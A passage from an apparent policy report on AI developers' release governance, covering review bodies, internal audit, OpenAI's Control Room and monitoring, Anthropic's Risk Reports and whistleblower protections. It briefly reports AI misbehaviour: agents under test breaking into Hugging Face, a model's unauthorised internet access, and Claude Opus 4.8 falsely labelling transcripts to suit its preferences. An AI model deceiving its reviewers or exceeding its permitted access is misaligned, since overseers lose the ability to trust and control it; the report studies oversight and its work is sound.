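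| Tesla video | Sworn testimony by a Tesla engineer | It showed what Tesla could build | Journalists, then a lawsuit |
| Llama 4 leaderboard entry | Meta's own small print | Custom variants are routine | Users compared the two versions |
| OpenAI's testing controls | Allegations in a lawsuit, after a breach OpenAI admits | The suit singles out OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the attack |

In nearly every case in the table, someone checked the claim against a source the claimant did not control. Most of these checks required no technical skill. Murati and Toner each asked one question, and the Californian officials learned what they needed by talking to colleagues elsewhere in government.

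This pattern may partly reflect how cases become public. A misleading claim that nobody checked is unlikely to appear in this table. The cases also disproportionately involve companies that powerful people sued or that regulators licensed.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

There appears to be no public sworn testimony or official finding that an executive at Anthropic, Google or xAI misled an internal safety review. Each company has faced milder criticism.

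Like Tesla's drive, the Gemini video that Google released in December 2023 was a staged demonstration of a real system. The model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw, but Google told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and written prompts. A note with the video disclosed that Google had shortened the answers and removed delays, but viewers could still easily mistake it for a live conversation. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said the prompts and answers were real and the video was meant to inspire developers.

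xAI published a chart in February 2025 in which its Grok 3 models beat an OpenAI model on a mathematics test. Grok's best scores came from letting it answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer. The chart left out the OpenAI model's score under the same procedure. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. Outsiders could spot the omission within days because the missing score was already public, which would not be true of an unpublished safety test.

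The closest documented event at Anthropic is a lapse that the company disclosed in October 2024. It had finished a round of safety tests three days later than its own policy required, and it judged that the delay had posed little risk. Nothing suggests that it misled anyone about the tests. The Anthropic executives who dismiss a false safety result in the Atlas simulation are fictional.

These differences are weak evidence that OpenAI is less honest than its competitors. Much of what is known about the DSB became public because a wealthy co-founder sued, and his lawyers obtained private messages and questioned executives under oath. No one has examined release decisions at the other three companies in this way. Doing so might reveal nothing, or it might reveal conversations like the one between Murati and Kwon.

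### Invented emergencies

There seems to be no documented case of an AI company planning to invent an emergency to justify a deployment. The two closest episodes concern money and come from Farrow and Marantz's reporting on OpenAI's early years.

In the summer of 2017, they write, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project", a huge state programme to build AI that matches humans in general, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials pressed him for evidence, he answered, "I've heard things." He later promised to send one official evidence but never did. Altman told the magazine that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way. He may have been exaggerating rumours he believed. The claim was meant to secure funding rather than to justify a deployment, since OpenAI had no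 such system to deploy at the time.

The other episode was what staff called the "countries plan". According to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, its president Greg Brockman wanted to create a situation in which all nations had to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. The plan would have created a real emergency rather than just claiming that one existed. Brockman says he was not serious, but several people involved and documents from the time suggest that executives grew more excited about the idea, and they discussed it with at least one potential donor. They dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

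The check on the China claim was an official who asked for evidence, and the check on the countries plan was a group of employees the company could not risk losing. Neither would be reliable in a hurried release meeting, where executives may have a day to decide and the staff who would object may not know about the claim. OpenAI's rules now require it to rigorously confirm a competitor's dangerous release before adjusting its own safeguards. This is a better protection, as long as someone other than the person raising the alarm confirms the release.

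## Internal review and audit at AI developers

Mira Murati chose to ask the lawyer about a claim of legal clearance and discovered that it was doubtful. A company can make such checks routine by settling in advance who writes a deployment justification, who challenges it, who decides and who can overrule the decision. The large AI developers have all published some rules on this. Most leave the decision to executives, and the rules differ mainly in how easily an objection can reach the board.

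### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's review body is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are company leaders appointed by top management. It can only make recommendations. Under the 2025 rules, which OpenAI plans to revise, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and may reject them.

OpenAI's board has strong formal powers. CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023) reports that the board received the "right to reverse decisions" by the company's leadership that year. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the board's Safety and Security Committee later gained the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. There seems to be no public record of either body using these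 powers against the executives. Perhaps no proposed release warranted it, or perhaps the committee never saw the evidence that would have made it object.

OpenAI's current wording also leaves some room to avoid the reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Somebody therefore has to choose which judgements the group sees, and a team in a hurry has a reason to call its own case routine. A review body can do little when others don't wait for it, as happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India.

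At Anthropic, the chief executive decides on deployment together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a safety case before the general release of any model that has reached a danger threshold, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate. For some risks, the same applies to large-scale internal use. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. xAI planned in the same year to give each major risk an "owner", but it described no separate group to challenge that person.

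| Developer | Who writes the case | Who challenges it | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams that test the model and build its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board; its committee can delay a release | Reports that its committee requests |
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Other staff, usually also outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | The report, the decision and the internal criticism |
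| Google DeepMind | Teams working on the model and its safeguards | Internal governance body | The same body | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Research or product team | Reviewers from several fields, as needed | Leadership team | Not stated | Not stated |

In all four companies, the internal reviewers ultimately work for the executives whose plans they review. Advice that a chief executive can reject is still useful if the board will read a record of the rejection. OpenAI could easily arrange this by sending its board committee every recommendation that the leadership rejects, without waiting for the committee to ask.

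### OpenAI's new rules for training

For most models, OpenAI's older rules focused on the period before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability. It requires them during development as well only for models with "Critical" capability, which could open entirely new routes to severe harm. That distinction became hard to maintain after agents under test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra models might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

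OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first response. The company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. For models above a certain capability level, it also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

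That rule reverses the burden of proof the Challenger engineers faced. But it applies to alarms raised during research, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent for disagreements about a release.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection that AI developers write safety cases only once development is over, because a case for a training run is written before anyone has announced a launch date. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case approved it without reading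 the underlying reports.

Several senior people would review each training safety case, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A veto is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's advice, because one reviewer can stop the run without persuading anyone else.

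The vetoes protect less if the people holding them share goals or a boss. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice-president who leads both research and safety (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That is a sensible aim, since reviewers who arrive in the last week can change very little. But a head of safety who vetoes a run would now be blocking work that their own manager is partly responsible for. The board could reduce this problem by setting the head of safety's pay and requiring its own approval for any dismissal.

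The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in write-once storage, where people can add new records but cannot change or delete old ones. This is meant to help investigators after an incident and to prevent accidental edits, but it would also stop a manager from deleting an awkward test run. It cannot help if nobody recorded the run.

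The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes an OpenAI system called Control Room that comes closer to solving that problem. Every research job, including every test, gets its own identifier. Before a model produces any output, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which refuses if someone has halted the job. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop working until it recovers. OpenAI also keeps checking whether anyone is running models outside the system.

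OpenAI built Control Room to stop dangerous models, but it might be just as useful against selective reporting. A team that ran a safety test five times would leave five entries, and could not easily add an unrecorded sixth run, because the model would produce no output. It isn't public whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee can see these entries.

Any job that uses a model as an agent also needs an approved safety case before Control Room lets it run. This makes access depend on approval, which the old deployment safety board could not do. The danger is that approval becomes routine. If a company starts 500 such jobs a day and an approver spends ten minutes on each, the reading takes more than 80 hours. Staff will presumably reuse the same text for similar jobs, which is fine for most of them, but somebody needs to notice the job that is different.

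### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 in July. The main document under it is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, and has to explain why the benefits of continuing justify the risks. Anthropic publishes a system card when a new model comes out, but may not cover the model in a Risk Report until months later, unless it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

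In-house experts draft the report. Anthropic then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and this criticism and make the decision. They then send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors.

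Sending directors the criticism along with the report is probably the best feature of the process. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt after officials had removed the lawyers' doubts from the proposal, whereas Anthropic's directors should be able to read what the critics wrote. But the directors normally read the criticism after the executives have approved the report, and the policy does not require anyone to answer it. A director who sees an unanswered objection to a model already in use would have to restart the argument.

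Anthropic's Board and Trust have to approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models create most of it anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also singles out this situation. A stronger check makes sense here because the argument is tempting, evidence about rivals is usually poor, and an executive who wanted to invent an emergency would probably use some version of it. However, if executives decide whether marginal risk played a "major role", they can avoid the extra approval by emphasizing other arguments.

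Anthropic also shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. If each reader had a 1% chance of noticing and reporting an omission, the chance that at least one would do so would be 18% with 20 readers and 87% with 200. These figures assume that readers act independently, which is optimistic, because each may expect someone else to speak up. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance received the unredacted report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing, and it now gives the others a minimally redacted version.

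Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of its scaling policy, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that investigators rejected, so dismissing a report does not keep it from the board. If a report is about the officer, a board member must be among those who can receive it. The scaling policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, although Anthropic has a separate and more detailed policy on reports of suspected breaches.

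Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is not an independent check, because the same person approves releases, oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. About once a year, the company commissions an outside firm or expert to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could confirm that the company collected internal criticism, but would not judge whether the company was right to dismiss that criticism in its report.

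Since April 2026, the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). It also contributes a closing commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). A trustee who suspected that a report was misleading could therefore seek a second opinion through the outside review and raise the concern publicly in the commentary.

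Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might secretly pursue aims of their own. An AI model may well find gaps that tired employees miss. But Claude Opus 4.8 often labelled transcripts falsely when the truthful label would lead to an outcome that conflicted with its preferences, so Claude's approval of a report about Claude models should provide little reassurance, and its criticism would be more informative.

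Critics of the policy object more to what it can require than to its procedure. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and version 3 dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including this change and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. When fewer results can stop a release, staff have less reason to hide results, but a reviewer who finds something alarming also has fewer rules to enforce.

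### What an internal audit unit would add

None of these arrangements amounts to the internal audit unit that Schuett proposed. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out a design for such a unit in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators mostly examined specific capabilities and safeguards of individual models.

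No developer appears to have publicly described an internal audit unit that checks deployment justifications. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies normally do, but have not said that these auditors examine the safety case for a model. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. If it lists on the New York Stock Exchange, it will have to set up an internal audit function, which the exchange requires of listed companies. It could limit the auditors to accounts and financial controls or also have them review its Risk Reports.

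A chief audit executive would lead the unit and propose a work plan for the board to approve. Gomez and colleagues distinguish between audits of models, systems and governance. In model audits, auditors check whether the tests reflect what the model can really do. These audits require scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date as soon as someone discovers a new way around the safeguards. System audits cover things like logs, access controls and monitoring. Governance audits cover who approved what, whether concerns reached the right people, and how executives used their power to override. They are the cheapest of the three and cause the least delay, and their findings stay valid the longest.

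Most ways of misleading a review body leave traces in the systems and the governance. The main exception is a test designed to be passed, which only a specialist is likely to recognise. Partly for this reason, Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed audit unit, with a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside experts when needed.

Giving auditors the access they need is harder than finding people with the right skills. The auditors would need interviews, incident records, internal test results and sometimes the code, and each additional person who sees this material could leak it. The paper suggests giving auditors different levels of access, letting them read the most sensitive material only in a secure room, or ending their access after a fixed period. These arrangements can work as long as the auditors choose what to read, but if managers choose for them, the auditors have the same problem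 as the review body.

Frequent releases are another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss the chance to influence about three releases. Auditing every release in depth would be expensive, but auditing a random selection may be enough to deter misleading justifications. If auditors examine one release in three and find 75% of the misleading justifications in those, a product lead who misleads reviewers has a 25% chance of being caught. In the earlier example, where misleading the reviewers gains 10 and being exposed loses 40, the expected loss would then equal the gain. For this to work, the product lead must not know in advance which releases the auditors will pick.

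### Auditing one release

Suppose the auditors pick the invented company's computer-operating model after the product team has submitted its justification. Auditors normally check records in two directions. In *vouching*, they start from a statement and look for the evidence behind it, which exposes made-up claims like the legal clearance. In *tracing*, they start from the records and check that each item appears in the report, which exposes omissions like the four failed runs. A review body that reads only the team's report can do some vouching but no tracing.

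The auditors might begin by choosing 20 statements from the justification and asking for the source of each. Next, they would take the log of all the model's safety test runs and check whether the report includes the results. They may not have time to interpret every run, so they might trace a random sample. If the log holds 200 runs and the report omits ten, tracing 40 at random gives the auditors about a 90% chance of finding at least one omission. If the report omits only one run, the chance is 20%. Matching run identifiers automatically would work better than sampling, if the report gives them.

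The auditors would also confirm that the tested model is the one the company plans to release. They would ask each member of the review body separately what they had read and whether they had objected, because minutes often record only the conclusion. A few weeks after the release, they would check whether the safeguards described in the justification are running. They might find, for example, that the largest customers have switched off the monitoring software.

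Most of this work can be done during launch preparations, which weakens the objection that audit causes delays. Other objections are more serious. In a company run by its founder, an audit chief who depends on the founder's goodwill may learn to pick harmless topics. A clean audit can also reassure directors too much, since confirming that the company followed its process does not show that the model is safe. The evidence that internal audit prevents misconduct at ordinary companies is only correlational, and no one has tested whether it does so at an AI developer.

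### A control for each stage

Several people handle a deployment justification, and a false or selective claim can enter at any point. The controls that could stop such claims are at very different stages of adoption.

| Stage | Control | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Tests and pass marks fixed in advance | Partly in use at OpenAI; Anthropic dropped it in 2024 |
| Testing | Testers from outside the product team | In use, often through outside evaluators |
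| Recording | A complete log that nobody can edit | Job identifiers in use at OpenAI; write-once transcripts recommended; central logs planned at Anthropic |
| Writing | A written case against the release | Only proposed, though Anthropic collects criticism |
| Deciding | Objections recorded and answered | Recorded at Anthropic; a duty to answer them only proposed |
| Expanding | A fresh review before wider use | In use at OpenAI between stages; only proposed for each increase in users or powers |

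*Planning.* According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a danger threshold, but the final verdict is a "holistic judgment" that also considers all the other evidence. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance, but in October 2024 it replaced them with a general argument that the model is far enough from the threshold. It explained that fixed tests may miss new dangers and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Both concerns are fair, but a registered plan that the team can openly amend would address both.

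Developers already pay outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. OpenAI has also begun to admit embedded assessors, though Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints about the assessors' limited access. These arrangements seem to lack the unannounced repeat checks that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. No developer has described a second team that reruns a random share of the first team's safety tests.

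Anthropic's plan goes further than OpenAI's on record-keeping. By the time AI can automate its research, Anthropic wants central logs of all critical development work, and it wants AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Executives are insiders too, and the policy's advice to the whole industry mentions controls that would bind a company's chief executive. The logs will help guard against misleading justifications only if someone outside the chief executive's control can search them.

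No AI developer seems to require a full written case against a release. A tester with access to the same records as the product team could write two pages on why the company should wait, before reading that team's summary. Where possible, the tester should have real doubts about the release, because appointed devil's advocates did worse than sincere dissenters in Nemeth's experiments. If no one on the staff admits to doubts, that is also worth telling the board, although it may only mean that no one wants to write the case.

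Recorded dissent means that each reviewer who disagrees with a deployment decision signs a short statement, and the person who overrules them writes down why. This protects reviewers, who can later show that they objected, and makes overruling them slightly uncomfortable. However, lawyers may advise staff not to put doubts in writing that a court could later read. Following that advice will reduce the company's legal risk but make its decisions less safe.

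OpenAI documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might stop being valid. These conditions could automatically trigger a new review. For example, if the justification assumed that monitoring covered every customer, the first exemption should prompt a new review. Anthropic's triggers depend mostly on the abilities of a new model. A trigger of this kind would not apply if an existing model gained ten times as many users or permission to make payments. When an internal model turns out to be much riskier than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may already be using the model during that time. However, Anthropic's August report does describe a review before internal deployment.

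### What is known about practice

Anthropic has published one of the few reviews of how a developer followed its own rules. In 2024 it reviewed the first year of its policy and listed four shortfalls, including a three-day delay. More importantly, some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several answers. Leaving these out tends to make a model look less dangerous. Anthropic disclosed the omission in its internal report on the model and judged it unlikely that the tests had seriously underestimated the model's abilities.

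This is evidence that a company can find its own mistakes and admit them. It is weaker evidence that such a review would find a deception, because nobody had tried to hide these lapses. Anthropic also made the mistakes, found them, and judged them harmless itself. Part of its remedy was to relax the rules, for instance by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three. Anthropic may well have been right that the shorter interval led to rushed work, but a board would want a view on that from someone who was not responsible for missing the deadline.

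Vague rules make these checks difficult. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that it was complying and had clarified ambiguous language in its framework in the model's safety report, according to Nolan (2026). Whoever is right, OpenAI published the clarification with the release that depended on it. An auditor can't tell whether a company followed a rule if the company decides what the rule means while applying it. The board's committee could settle such questions as they come up and record the answers before the next launch.

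The most detailed criticism from inside a release process comes from David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. As The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports, he wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He objects to what the company calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems and strengthens safeguards when problems emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he says OpenAI has less redundancy than industries like nuclear power. He thinks he should have stayed to fight for change, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible.

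An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before any customer had the model, which supports this reply. The two training pauses support it less, because one followed the attack on Hugging Face and the other followed a model's unauthorised access to the internet. Both fit Robinson's description of a company that repairs its safeguards after they fail.

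Robinson's complaint is about speed and standards. Neither news report mentions any claim by him that someone falsified a safety report or misled the Safety Advisory Group, and a hurried process can still produce truthful reports. He is also only one person, and satisfied employees have little reason to write essays about the process. But probably few people have seen more of these reports, and part of his account is undisputed. In the July memo on the reorganisation, Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter.

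Haste can make a review less honest as well as less careful. Twelve launches in three and a half years is about one every 15 weeks, so a reviewer who asks for two more weeks of tests is asking for a noticeable part of that time. Under that pressure, a reviewer may accept a summary instead of the log, or a colleague's word instead of the lawyer's. An internal auditor could settle some of the disagreement between Robinson and OpenAI without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. For each of the 12 launches, the auditor would look up how many days the reviewers had, how often they asked for more evidence, how often they got it, and which results arrived only after the decision.

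## Staff reporting channels and whistleblower protection at AI developers

An internal auditor may examine only some releases, but the people who run the tests are involved in every one. They can warn the board about a misleading justification if they know where to report it and expect to keep their jobs. In early 2024, people at OpenAI had good reason to doubt that they could criticise the company safely.

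### Exit agreements and the right to warn

According to The Information, OpenAI used to make departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. That equity could be worth more than everything else an employee owned. After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it, released most former employees from their agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's equity.

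The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

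In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching a regulator. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever barring such reports, and that October it became the first major AI company to publish its internal reporting policy. Anthropic published a narrower policy a little over a year later. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished company policies cover other concerns.

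OpenAI now says it uses non-disparagement agreements only when both sides agree to be bound, and that its confidentiality clauses do not restrict reports to regulators. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024. Meta still enforces a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

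### One report under OpenAI's policy

Suppose a tester at OpenAI learns, two weeks before a release, that a colleague plans to show the Safety Advisory Group one successful run of a safety test and leave out four failed runs. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, distinguishes between misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes intentional breaches of company policy on the safe testing of AI. Safety concerns include failures to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in the launch process.

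OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. The colleague has not presented anything yet, so it may be too early to call this misconduct, but the tester can still raise it as a safety concern. The company's rules therefore seem to protect the tester even though no law has been broken. This is not certain, because OpenAI defines a safety concern as a worry that its technology could cause harm, and the tester may know only that the report is incomplete, not whether the model is dangerous.

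The tester can report misconduct to a manager, the legal department, human resources or the compliance team. OpenAI prefers that staff first raise safety concerns through normal discussion, because people outside a project often lack the context to judge them. But the tester can go to the compliance team at any time, or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service the team manages. The line accepts anonymous reports, and OpenAI says it cannot see the technical data that would identify the sender. Compliance staff can send questions through the line without learning who is answering.

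Anonymity protects a person who reports a problem less when few people know about it. For example, if only four people have seen a set of failed runs and one of them reports it anonymously, each of the others can narrow the source down to three people, without any technical data.

The next steps depend on how the compliance team classifies the report. If the team treats it as a report of misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days and checks the proposed investigators for conflicts of interest. An investigator then collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a rule. The tester should get an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. Thirty to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, OpenAI may also check whether the person who made the report has suffered for it.

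If the compliance team treats the report as a safety concern, it consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are, or pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says the review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the tester when the review ends but sets no deadline.

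The right question to ask about a misleading justification is whether the decision-makers have enough information, but answering it requires the kind of fact-finding that OpenAI reserves for misconduct. Without it, the experts might ask the colleague about the four missing runs, hear that they were software glitches and close the matter. OpenAI could fix this by investigating every allegation that reviewers received false or incomplete evidence, whichever category it falls into.

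The policy also has no rule that pauses a release during a review. With the release two weeks away, the model could reach customers before even the 30-day update. A company could let the compliance team delay a release by a few days when an employee's report concerns the evidence for that release. That should be long enough to compare the test report with the log.

### When the report is about an executive

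Under OpenAI's policy, after a misconduct investigation, the investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any punishment. This works badly if the chief executive is the one who told the tester to drop the four runs. OpenAI may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but its policy has no separate route for complaints about top executives.

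OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that staff can report to a board member and that its investigators can examine senior management without approval. If this is true, OpenAI could easily say so in its policy and name the board member. An employee about to accuse the chief executive will probably read the policy first, and is unlikely to read an outside organisation's survey.

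OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company. It lists several American agencies and Congress, and mentions the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. Journalists and private safety organisations are not authorities, and the policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there sometimes protects people who go public.

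AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the 13-page policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. AIWI had criticised the three-page 2024 policy, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It praised the larger role for the compliance team, since a company's lawyers have a duty to protect the company. But the policy still does not explain how independent the compliance team is from executives, and it gives staff no way to appeal. Outside the EU appendix, it does not require a reporter's consent before OpenAI shares identifying details.

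### How the developers' policies compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) includes the newest comparison of reporting policies at AI developers. The November 2025 scores come from the previous edition. The earliest scores, from July 2025, are in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which also scored ISO 37002, the international standard for reporting systems, at 8.35 as a benchmark.

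| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the 2026 edition, the institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection, investigation, oversight of the system, and AI safety. It used public documents and the companies' answers to its survey, and gave zero where it had no information. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, so an item in the AI safety group, which has four items, counts twice as much as one in the reporting channels group, which has eight.

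These scores are based on documents and the companies' descriptions of themselves, so they can rise when a company discloses more. Google's score more than tripled between July and November 2025. It still hadn't published a full policy, but it had given detailed answers to the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta's score more than doubled in the edition for which it answered the survey, while the company was still enforcing its agreement against Wynn-Williams.

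Small differences between the leaders' scores mean very little. In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting, down from ten, although its policy describes such a system. Correcting this item would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6 and remove almost all of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI also got full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI could not find this channel in the policy.

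The item most relevant to misleading justifications is whether a company protects people who report that it deceived outside evaluators, regulators or the public, suppressed safety results, or did not adequately disclose risks to regulators and the public. Anthropic, Google and Meta scored ten on this item, and OpenAI scored two. In its survey answers, OpenAI did not select misleading communications to outsiders as a concern its policy explicitly covers. None of the 29 items covers deception of the company's own reviewers or board. The institute could add one that does, since outsiders often receive false information only after an internal review has accepted it.

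### What California law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable, so staff also need legal protection. Most American technology companies employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that a policy creates legal rights only if it explicitly says so.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the state's main whistleblower law. It forbids an employer to punish an employee for telling a public authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate, about conduct that the employee reasonably believes is illegal. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Since 2024, the law has presumed that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation until the employer offers a legitimate reason.

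Section 1102.5 does little for the tester if no law requires a company to show its own reviewers every test run. The right-to-warn letter had criticized the same gap. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on proposals for regulating advanced AI, noted that other whistleblower laws commonly protect reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken the law.

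SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap. It protects reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. SB 53 also protects reports that the developer has violated SB 53 itself, including its ban on false safety statements.

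This protection applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester probably qualifies, but a salesperson who overhears the plan probably does not, and neither does a contractor. The danger also has to be large. If the four failed runs show that the model helps people make a biological weapon, the tester has a strong case. If they show that it sometimes deletes customers' files, SB 53 probably doesn't protect the tester until the company repeats the false result in a public safety report, and it might not even then.

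SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, developers must tell their officers and directors about the reports, except that an officer or director accused in a report is not told about it. AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to the monthly or quarterly updates, or to the yearly notice of rights that the law requires developers to give staff. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees cannot tell from the policy. Illinois has since adopted similar protection and the same kind of anonymous channel in its AI law, SB 315.

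### Europe and Washington

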